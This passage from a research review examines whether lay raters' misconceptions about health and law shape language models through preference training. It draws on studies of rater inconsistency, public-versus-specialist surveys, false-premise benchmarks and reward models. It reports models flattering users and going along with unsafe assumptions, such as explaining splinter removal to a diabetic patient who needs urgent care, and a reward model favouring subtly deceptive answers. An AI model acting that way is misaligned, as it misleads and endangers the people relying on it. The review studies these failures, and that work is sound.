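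The researchers measured how common the problem is by looking for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was about 36%. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, but gave 0 to much the same request in different words.

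Such inconsistency was linked to lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, so it did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were on average 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. A developer's choice of which raters to keep can therefore change the labels considerably, even if the instructions and prompts stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

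A developer could not find inconsistent raters by asking about their backgrounds, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the differences in consistency. Repeating some questions would identify these raters, at extra cost, but it would not identify people who are consistently wrong. The researchers make a similar point about raters who apply their own reading of a word such as "helpful" every time and so pass any test of consistency. A rater convinced that antibiotics cure colds would pass too, but the developer might remove a rater who had begun to doubt this and so gave different answers on different days.

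## Where the public and specialists differ, and which side models take

Raters' errors matter most when many raters share them. Surveys that give the public and professionals the same questions can show which misconceptions are common. Researchers have since given some of those questions to language models, mostly in psychiatry. In medicine, they have mainly tested how models respond when a patient's question rests on a mistaken assumption.

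### Drugs, vitamins and counsellors

In 1995 interviewers described the symptoms of a person with either depression or schizophrenia to 2,031 Australian adults, without giving the diagnosis, and asked whether various treatments would help or harm the person. Jorm, Korten and colleagues (1997), in *Mental health literacy*, report that 42% expected antidepressants to harm the person with depression and only 29% expected them to help, while 57% thought vitamins, minerals, tonics and herbal medicines would be helpful and 3% harmful. For the person with schizophrenia, 23% thought antipsychotic drugs would be helpful and 34% harmful. Controlled trials had already shown that antidepressants and antipsychotics work.

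The team also surveyed 872 general practitioners, 1,128 psychiatrists and 454 clinical psychologists. Jorm, Korten and colleagues report in *Helpfulness of interventions for mental disorders*, also from 1997, that the professionals gave much higher ratings than the public to antidepressants for depression, and to antipsychotics and admission to a psychiatric ward for schizophrenia. The public rated vitamins and special diets higher than the professionals did for both conditions.

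Some of the public's less orthodox opinions were reasonable. Most people recommended more physical activity, and Jorm and colleagues cite evidence that exercise may help with depression. Electroconvulsive therapy had the worst reputation of any treatment, and 72% called it harmful for the person with depression. But that person was not ill enough to need it, so a psychiatrist might also have advised against it.

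Public opinion has also changed. In *Public recognition of mental disorders and beliefs about treatment*, Reavley and Jorm (2012) compared the 1995 answers with those from two later national surveys. The table shows the share of people who thought each treatment would help.

| Treatment | 1995 | 2003/4 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants for depression | 29% | 48% | 59% |
| Antipsychotics for early schizophrenia | 23% | 34% | 48% |
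| Psychiatric ward for early schizophrenia | 18% | 33% | 43% |
| Vitamins and similar remedies for depression | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Special diet for depression | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The public moved towards the professionals on drugs and hospital care, but further away from what professionals had said in the 1990s about special diets. Some of the change may come from the method, since interviewers visited people at home in 1995 and telephoned them in 2011, when a much smaller share agreed to take part. Still, a rise from 29% to 59% is large, and it would be unwise to assume that today's raters think as Australians did in 1995.

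In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, Levkovich (2025) gave similar vignettes to two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and compared their recommendations with those of 1,536 health professionals. ChatGPT-4 recommended antidepressants for depression every time, while the rates for the other models and the professional groups ranged from 59% to 95%. All of these results are very different from the public's answers in 1995.

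On counsellors, the models were closer to the public than to psychiatrists and psychologists. Three of the four models recommended a counsellor for depression every time, and Claude did so 80% of the time. In the 2011 survey, 86% of the Australian public thought a counsellor would help. The same share of general practitioners recommended one, but only 49% of psychiatrists and 53% of psychologists did.

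This agreement is limited evidence that the models side with the public, because they recommended nearly everything. They suggested telephone counselling for depression 80–100% of the time, and generally favoured exercise and other activities more often than the professionals did. A model that approves of every option will agree with the public about counsellors and with psychiatrists about drugs. A better test would make the model choose between options, for instance by asking whether someone with depression should try vitamins before an antidepressant.

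### Recovery from schizophrenia

An earlier study found a clearer difference between the public and professionals. For *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts, and the General Public* (2024), Elyoseph and Levkovich asked four chatbots in August 2023 what would most likely happen to a young person with schizophrenia who received suitable treatment. They collected 20 answers from each chatbot and compared them with older Australian surveys of the public and four professions. The table leaves out Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, because its answers were much like ChatGPT-4's.

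| Most likely result with treatment | Public | Psychiatrists | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery, no further problems | 30% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full recovery, but problems will probably recur | 44% | 52% | 25% | 35% | 0% |
| Partial recovery | 10% | 6% | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| Partial recovery, but problems will probably recur | 14% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
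| No improvement, or worse | 1% | under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The public was too optimistic here. Almost a third expected a full and lasting recovery, whereas Elyoseph and Levkovich cite an analysis of 114 follow-up studies in which complete recovery rates ranged from 11% to 33%. The researchers concluded that the predictions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard were in line with the professionals' rather than the public's, while ChatGPT-3.5's were more pessimistic than everyone else's.

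The conclusion depends on comparing averages. With the six possible answers numbered from 1 (best outcome) to 6 (worst), psychiatrists average about 2.9, ChatGPT-4 2.75 and the public 2.1. But ChatGPT-4 chose plain "partial recovery" three times out of four, an answer only 6% of psychiatrists gave. Most psychiatrists expected problems to recur after a full or partial recovery, while ChatGPT-4 expected this in only a quarter of its answers. With just 20 answers from each chatbot, the lack of a statistically significant difference is also weak evidence of agreement.

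ChatGPT-3.5's pessimism about recovery is the opposite of the public's error, so whatever caused it, the model did not simply copy the most common public view. In the later study, Levkovich again found that models predicted full recovery less often than professionals did, this time across several conditions. Elyoseph and Levkovich worry that such pessimism could discourage patients from starting or continuing treatment.

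### Stigma

People can favour psychiatric treatment and still not want a psychiatric patient living next door. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested models for this kind of attitude with material from a national survey of the American public. Their vignettes described a person with depression, alcohol dependence or schizophrenia, or a control person with ordinary daily troubles. They varied the person's gender, race and education to produce 72 vignettes and asked 14 questions about each, including how willing the model would be to have the person live next door and how likely the person was to be violent.

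The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models. To give the models the best chance of doing well, they started with instructions that summarised good practice in therapy, including not to stigmatise. GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the four Llama models, did so 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards the control person. Most models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Larger models were not consistently better, since Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70B version but better than the 8B one.

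Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. All except Llama 2 also always answered that they would be unwilling to work closely with someone who had schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Llama 3.1 405B almost always rated the person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent towards others.

Only the answer about violence makes a factual claim that could be a misconception. The others express a wish for social distance. Those questions are odd ones to ask a model. It has no family, for example, so it has to answer a question about someone marrying into its family as some imagined person. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not predict how a model behaves in other settings. A chatbot that refuses in a survey to "work closely" with someone may still treat a user with the same diagnosis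 well.

It is also unclear whether the models are closer to the public or to clinicians. The questions come from a survey of the public, but the main results do not compare the models' answers with people's. GPT-4o's 38% could be higher or lower than the figure for the public or for psychiatrists, who may also hold stigmatising attitudes.

Moore and colleagues did compare models with human therapists on another task. They wrote ten messages that a client with a serious symptom, such as a delusion or mania, might send to a therapist, and checked whether the replies were clinically appropriate. The sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. When the symptom was a delusion, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately only about 45% of the time.

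One of the messages came from a client who was sure he was dead and couldn't understand why everyone was treating him normally. All the models asked him to say more, and none told him that he was alive. They are very unlikely to have learned from the public, or from anyone else, that a dead person can write messages. A model can therefore leave a false belief uncorrected without sharing it, which makes most tests of models in medicine harder to interpret.

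### Medical questions with a false premise

In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable share of the everyday health questions they collected from patients. They also report that models which do well on other tests struggle to identify these assumptions.

To study the problem in cancer care, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, collected 994 myths from public websites, many of them about treatment. For example:

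- People with colorectal cancer need a colostomy bag for the rest of their lives. In fact, surgeons can often reconnect the bowel.
- Doctors can do nothing for advanced lymphoma. In fact, it is treatable, and in some cases curable.
- A woman without symptoms can skip cervical cancer screening. In fact, early cervical cancer may cause no symptoms, which is why screening matters.

A published list of myths suggests that someone thought these beliefs were common enough to correct, but it doesn't show what share of the public holds them. The evidence that the public and specialists differ is therefore weaker here than in psychiatry.

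Zhu and colleagues had three models write patients' questions that took a myth for granted. In one, someone asks how their uncle, who has colorectal cancer and expects to wear a colostomy bag forever, can manage social situations with it. A chatbot could give kind and sensible advice without mentioning that he may not need the bag. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered without recognising the false premise. Cancer specialists then reviewed 888 of them and approved 585 for the final test.

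The researchers gave the test to 17 models and counted an answer as correct only if it fully dealt with the false premise. GPT-5 did best, but no model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, did this for more than 43% of the questions. The test included only questions that an older model had failed, so the results don't show how often models fail with ordinary patients, but they do show that newer models still fail on most of these questions.

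GPT-4 Turbo gave mostly sound advice about cancer in a preliminary study, so the low scores don't mean that the models know little about the disease. Three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 real questions from patients and their families, without knowing who had written each answer. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, while the licensed social workers who had originally answered the questions averaged 3.20. The social workers had less medical training than an oncologist, so the result doesn't show that the model was as good as a specialist.

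When given carefully optimised instructions to watch for false premises, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified about 80% of them. Such instructions add little medical knowledge, so the model probably knew many of the relevant facts already. However, part of the gain came from flagging questions indiscriminately. With the same approach, the model also reported false premises in 41% of a separate set of questions that, according to the specialists, contained none. Models had wrongly flagged those questions before, which made them unusually tricky, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary use could be lower.

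### Knowing better and going along anyway

Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, come closest to distinguishing a model that shares a patient's false belief from one that only fails to correct it. They began with 33,090 questions from an online forum where verified clinicians answer the public. GPT-5 summarised the question each patient had asked and the question the clinician had actually answered. Where the two differed substantially, the clinician had often rejected a false or unsafe assumption and redirected the conversation. Further filtering left 1,103 such exchanges, and the researchers tested five models on 100 of them.

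Each answer received two scores. The first records whether the model addressed at least one of the patient's false assumptions. The second records whether it accommodated an assumption, treating it as acceptable by giving the information the patient had asked for. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin for diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter. She needs urgent medical care. An answer that warns her of this and then explains how to remove the splinter both addresses her assumption and accommodates it. GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed with physicians on 93% of the judgements they checked.

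The last column of the table shows how often the models still accommodated an assumption after the researchers gave them a list of the patient's false assumptions, taken from the clinician's answer.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated it | Accommodated it despite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
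| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5's first two figures add up to 161%, so in at least 61 of the 100 answers it must have challenged something the patient believed and then given the unsafe or misguided help anyway. Physicians read ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed an assumption and found that in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, so a worried patient could easily miss it.

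The last column is even stronger evidence that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. When the false assumptions were spelled out, Claude Opus 4.5 still accommodated a third of them and GPT-5 well over half. It is more plausible that a model shared the patient's misconception when it addressed none of the patient's assumptions, as happened with GPT-5 on 12 questions and Llama on 50. But even then, the model may have had the correct information and left it out.

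The comparison with doctors may make the models look worse than it should. Sambara and colleagues selected exchanges in which a clinician had redirected the patient, so the clinicians in the dataset succeeded by definition. It is unknown how often doctors in general would have done so. The second score is also strict, since an answer that urges the woman with diabetes to see a doctor at once can still fail for describing how to remove a splinter.

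The researchers suspect that models learn in training to treat "answering the question asked" as helpful, partly because the person who asks is often the one who rewards the answer. They did not train any models to test this. If they are right, lay raters could cause the problem without being misinformed about medicine. A rater who knows that an infected foot is dangerous for someone with diabetes may still prefer the answer that explains how to remove the splinter, because it seems more complete.

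A simple experiment could separate the two faults more cleanly. A researcher would ask a model whether most people with colorectal cancer need a permanent colostomy bag, then start a new conversation and ask for advice on living with the bag, in a question that assumes the false belief. A model that gets the first question wrong holds the misconception, at least in that setting. If it gets the first question right but accepts the belief in the second, it has failed to correct a mistake it could recognise. The researcher would need to repeat both questions many times and in different words.

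This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Training should favour the true claim if the model has learned a misconception. If the model has already learned the truth, the training it needs is in correcting users, even when they would rather have a direct answer.

### Dismissal and the insanity defence

Some mistaken beliefs about the law are widespread. In surveys of American workers in the 1990s, the legal scholar Pauline Kim found that most believed an employer could not lawfully fire someone without good cause. In nearly every US state employers generally can, unless a contract prevents it or the reason is illegal, such as the worker's race. Silver and colleagues showed in 1994 that the American public greatly overestimates how often defendants plead insanity and how often the plea succeeds.

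These beliefs would make useful tests of language models because the right answers are fairly clear. A researcher could ask a model whether a company in Missouri may fire a worker only because the manager dislikes him. A model that calls this illegal would agree with the workers in Kim's surveys rather than with the lawyers. The studies of psychiatry and cancer don't show what the result would be, since a model could answer questions about antidepressants accurately and still be wrong about employment law.

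Legal questions can also rest on false premises. A dismissed worker might ask how much compensation he can claim because his employer gave no reason, even where the law doesn't require one. A chatbot that can state this rule correctly might still draft an angry letter for him without mentioning it, and he could waste money on a hopeless claim.

Differences in law between countries complicate any such test. In many countries an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, so an answer that is wrong in Missouri can be correct elsewhere. A rater from one of those countries might prefer the wrong answer about Missouri because it matches the law at home, and much pretraining text also describes foreign law. A model could therefore make the same mistake as the American public without having learned it from them.

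### Why resemblance leaves the cause open

Even a close match between a model's beliefs and the public's would not show that raters were responsible, because the public also wrote much of the pretraining text, medical myths included. Both explanations therefore predict some resemblance, and what matters is how much more strongly one predicts it than the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(resemblance | raters) / P(resemblance | pretraining)

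If pretraining would make a model resemble the public almost as often as raters would, the resemblance is only weak evidence that raters caused the model's attitude. Suppose that the two explanations seem equally likely at first, and that a model would resemble the public with a probability of 80% if raters were the cause and 70% if pretraining were. Observing the resemblance multiplies the odds in favor of raters by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and raises the probability that they are responsible from 50% to only 53%. This calculation treats the two causes as mutually exclusive, although both may contribute.

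Raters may also differ from the public that the surveys describe. Only 13% of the Australians whom Jorm and colleagues interviewed had a bachelor's degree or higher, compared with about 90% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey. More than half of those contractors identified as Southeast Asian. Such a group may not share Australians' opinions about antidepressants. A developer could check cheaply by giving raters the survey questions before they start work.

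Beliefs on which raters and the pretraining text disagree would be more informative. Australians became much more favourable towards antidepressants between 1995 and 2011, but older, more hostile writing may still be online. If raters approved of the drugs and most of the text was hostile, hostile answers from the model would point to pretraining as the source. They would point to the raters if the reverse were true.

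## Can lay raters recognise a specialist error?

A survey can show that a misconception is common, but raters who hold it may change their minds when they read two answers and one explains well why it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well lay people judge answers about common misconceptions, health and the law, mostly without training a model on the results.

### Three ways to prefer a false answer

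Suppose a user's brother has not come home, and the user asks a chatbot when to call the police. One answer says that people have to wait 24 hours before they report someone missing. This is a popular misconception, and waiting could be dangerous. A rater might still choose that answer for any of these reasons:

- He shares the misconception, perhaps because he has seen it in crime dramas.
- He has no opinion and cannot check, because the developer forbids searching or pays too little for the time it takes.
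- He doubts the claim, but the answer is so fluent and confident that it wins him over.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. A link to official advice would probably be enough for the rater who could not check, but the rater who is sure of the 24-hour rule might never open it. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style would help only the rater who was swayed by the prose. To tell these failures apart, researchers would have to ask raters what they believe beforehand, let some of them consult sources, and vary the style of an answer while keeping its content the same.

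### Persuasive arguments for common misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues ran the closest early test of whether lay people prefer a correction to a false answer. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing truthfulness test and a podcast that debunks health and diet myths, and the rest from GPT-4. Many concern health, such as the belief that celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders. A few concern the law, such as the belief that you must wait 24 hours to report a missing person. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One of two answers agreed with him, and the other corrected him and explained why he was wrong.

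The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 answers for each misconception, and used a reward model to select the best one. Five crowdworkers, who were told not to look anything up, then chose between the two answers for each misconception, making 1,330 choices in all.

The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, gave each one of being true. This is an imperfect measure of how many people believe a misconception. Claude 2 gave 76% of them a probability below 1%, so about six of the eight levels fall between 0% and 1%.

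Some of the hardest items may not be misconceptions. The top level includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, and a dietitian could defend a version of either. The researchers checked GPT-4's suggestions with web searches but warn that some of the claims may be true. Workers who preferred an answer that agreed with such a claim may not have been wrong, which could explain part of the decline at the higher levels.

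The workers had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so they had no need to defend them. But they may have chosen wrongly because they already shared those beliefs, because they could not check either answer, or because the researchers had designed one answer to persuade them. Nobody asked the workers whether they shared the beliefs, and the experiment cannot separate the three causes. It probably overstates the effect of persuasion in ordinary preference data, where nobody instructs the model to deceive. It may be more realistic for a heavily optimised model, because training on people's approval also favours answers that people find convincing.

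Sharma and colleagues gave the same kinds of answers to the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and a model's judgements of harmlessness. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right." Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but at the hardest level the agreeing answer still scored higher for 45% of claims, or about 15 of some 33.

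The low scores for bare corrections may be reasonable, since a reader learns little from one sentence of disagreement. But they mean that a specialist's brief, accurate correction can score lower than a long, confident answer that is wrong, because the wrong answer explains more.

The reward model could also recognise errors better than its usual scores suggest. When the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of his own beliefs, the model favoured truthful answers more often. It must already have held some of the information needed to recognise the errors, but that information had too little influence on its usual scores.

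Such weaknesses matter when developers use the reward model to select answers. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used it to choose the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to deceive. The chosen answer failed to refute the misconception about 75% of the time. About 75% of the sets contained at least one truthful answer, so a perfect judge would have failed only about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore missed an available truthful answer for about half of these misconceptions.

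### Agreement in ordinary preference data

Raters also favoured agreement in data that Anthropic had collected for training. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters favoured truthful answers too. The researchers did not record whether the user's beliefs were true, so some of the agreement that raters favoured may have been correct.

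Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made this distinction. They examined three collections of human choices:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparisons, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer.
- Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers from two models.
- Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four answers.

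A Gemini model judged whether each of the user's claims was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
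| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claims by users open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

The overall gaps are modest, and the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of HH-RLHF pairs and 70% of Community Alignment pairs. In all three collections, the gap was larger than average when the user's factual claim was valid. Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for answers that agree with true claims, which weakens the case that raters simply reward flattery.

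Raters did not reliably prefer answers that corrected users who were wrong, though. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as an unreasonable view of a quarrel, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions, so this result fits the conjecture that the bias towards error is strongest when the person who asks the question also judges the answers. Other figures fit it less well. The overall gap was smaller in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, and when Arena users said something invalid but seemed open to correction, their votes slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The collections also differ in their questions, instructions and models, any of which could explain the contrast.

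Factual claims are a closer match than moral claims for misconceptions about medicine or law. In Community Alignment, American raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 3.4 points when the user's factual claim was valid and by 10.1 points when it was invalid. The second figure comes from 375 pairs but only about 125 choices, because choosing one answer out of four produces three pairs. It suggests that lay raters may reward agreement with false factual beliefs, but the analysis needs to be repeated with far more data.

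Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs only the preferred answer failed, and in 8.8% only the rejected one did. So when exactly one answer failed, raters chose it about 55% of the time, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who reliably noticed unwarranted agreement would have chosen these answers much less than half the time.

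The grader's mistakes may have pulled these figures towards 50%, the result that random labels would have given whatever the raters did. Its verdicts matched those of a human majority on 92% of 299 test items, but on the preference data they matched those of two other models only 71% and 78% of the time.

This kind of analysis can show that raters rewarded an unwarranted agreement, but it cannot show which of the three failures was responsible, or whether raters recognised the error and preferred the kinder answer anyway. The researchers also did not train a model on these human choices; their only training experiment used models as judges.

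### Advice that lay people cannot check

Raters can share a misconception only if a popular belief exists, and on many specialist questions there is none. For example, few people have an opinion on whether lung reduction surgery will cure air trapped under the skin. This question is one of 150 that *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) took from a website where doctors answer the public. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training has no obvious reason to trust one answer over the other.

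After four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, the researchers selected 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate ones, along with 30 answers by doctors. They recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments, and each participant judged ten answers. The table shows results from the experiment in which participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them. All scores except the percentages are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

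| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for training. If a rater judges one of each separately, with the probabilities in the first row, he will give both the same verdict 83% of the time. If he guesses in those cases, he will choose the accurate answer only about 54% of the time overall. A real rater might do better, because he sees two answers to the same question and may notice that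 they contradict each other.

"Inaccurate" is too strong for some of these answers. An answer went into that group if, for instance, three of the doctors said "maybe" and one said "yes" when asked whether it was accurate. These doctors also knew that a model had written the answers. Six other doctors, who did not know the source, rated the AI's and doctors' answers about equally accurate, whereas doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been acceptable, in which case the lay participants were less mistaken than they seem.

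The polish of the writing may also have influenced the participants. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score, but participants found the AI answers easier to understand. Some of the doctors had evidently typed in a hurry, and one wrote "circulaiton". The experiment cannot separate the effect of such slips from the effect of participants' inability to check the medicine. Shared misconceptions probably do not explain most of the results, because so many of the questions were about unfamiliar matters.

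In another of the experiments, Shekar and colleagues asked people to guess whether a doctor or a model had written an answer. Participants were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If the same holds for judgements of accuracy, developers cannot find the bad labels by asking raters how sure they are.

Legal advice is just as difficult for lay people to check. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), three specialist lawyers and ChatGPT answered 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Participants read one answer to each question and rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9. Fifty people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. When the researchers repeated this with 78 new participants,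 the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Among another 50 people, who did know the source, the ratings for ChatGPT and the lawyers did not differ significantly.

In one case, a council had refused permission for a homeowner's metal fence and told him to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the building is listed or stands in a protected area such as a national park. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence he was entitled to build. A lay reader could hardly tell this from the two texts alone, because both cite legislation and sound authoritative.

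Even so, the ratings do not show that participants missed such errors. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was accurate, and a person may believe that two pieces of advice are both correct but feel readier to act on one of them. For instance, when a tenant asked about keeping a dog, the lawyer warned that one possible case was "a hard argument to make", which gives the tenant good reason to feel less confident. Using these ratings as preference data would nevertheless penalise the lawyer for an honest warning.

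The experiments are better suited to detecting the influence of presentation, though only roughly. ChatGPT's advice was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words against 170 on average) and scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula, so neither greater length nor simpler language can explain why people were more willing to act on it. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound overconfident. To find out whether complexity or confidence mattered, researchers would have to present the same advice in different styles.

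### Model judges with lay preferences

A developer might try to avoid lay raters' errors by using a model as the judge, but the model may have similar preferences. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who each compared two OpenAI models' answers to 25 questions in their own field. Ten lay users per field made the same comparisons, and so did GPT-4, first with ordinary instructions and then with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

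| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| Judge with expert persona and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

With ordinary instructions, the judge agreed with lay users much more often than with specialists. The expert persona raised its agreement with specialists by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount, which is one question in a set of 25.

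Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 resembles lay users because developers mostly train such models on lay people's preferences. They did not test this, and pretraining on text written for the general public could have the same effect. GPT-4 and the lay users may also have preferred similar styles. In its explanations, GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, whereas specialists often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a client.

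The specialists also noticed errors and dangers that the judge missed. One dietitian objected that an answer would not help someone with diabetes, who needed to hear about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the user what condition he probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. Such advice can look helpful to a lay reader because it gives him a definite answer.

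The lay users only chose the better answer overall, so the experiment cannot show whether they missed these problems or noticed them and preferred the answer anyway. The specialists also compared the answers on particular qualities, such as accuracy. With ordinary instructions, the judge agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time about which answer was more accurate and 60% of the time about which was better overall. Much of their disagreement may therefore have been about tone or the amount of detail. The judge agreed with the dietitians about accuracy only 56% of the time, so factual disagreements may have mattered more in dietetics. The accuracy figures come from only about ten questions in each field.

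The agreement rates also set a minimum for how often lay users and specialists disagreed. There were only two answers to choose from, so a lay user and a dietitian must have disagreed whenever the judge agreed with only one of them. The judge disagreed with dietitians 36% of the time and with lay users 20% of the time, so lay users and dietitians disagreed at least 16% of the time, though the rate could be as high as 56%. For lay users and psychologists, the range is 20% to 60%. But dietitians disagreed with one another 25% of the time and psychologists 28%, so lay users may have disagreed with the specialists no more than the specialists disagreed among themselves.

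## Do raters or earlier training set a model's attitudes?

Lay raters sometimes choose false answers about health and the law. Their choices matter only if preference training can change what a model has already learned from web text and demonstrations. Researchers have studied each of these stages of training, but mostly using political opinions and personal values, and seldom medical or legal facts.

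### Misconceptions in the pretraining text

Language models were repeating popular misconceptions before any rater had judged their answers. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these mistakes imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely to follow the question in text like the model's training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. People do write this, so the model may have made the mistake because it learned its training text too well. Its wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 was not an imitative falsehood, because it came from learning too little from that text.

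The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health and law. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful, perhaps because they were better at predicting text, including text that contains misconceptions. These models are very old, and the researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly, so the 58% doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary use. But the results suggest that a model can learn misconceptions without being trained on raters' judgments.

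Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked in the pretraining text for the source of models' medical errors. They asked models two questions about each of 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. One asked directly whether there was any evidence for the claim, and the other assumed the claim was true, for example by asking how vaccines cause autism. The table shows the answers of four general models trained to follow instructions: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo and Llama 3.1.

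| Answer | Direct question | Question that presupposes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 85% | 54% |
| Neutral | 4% | 13% |
| Supported the claim | 10% | 31% |

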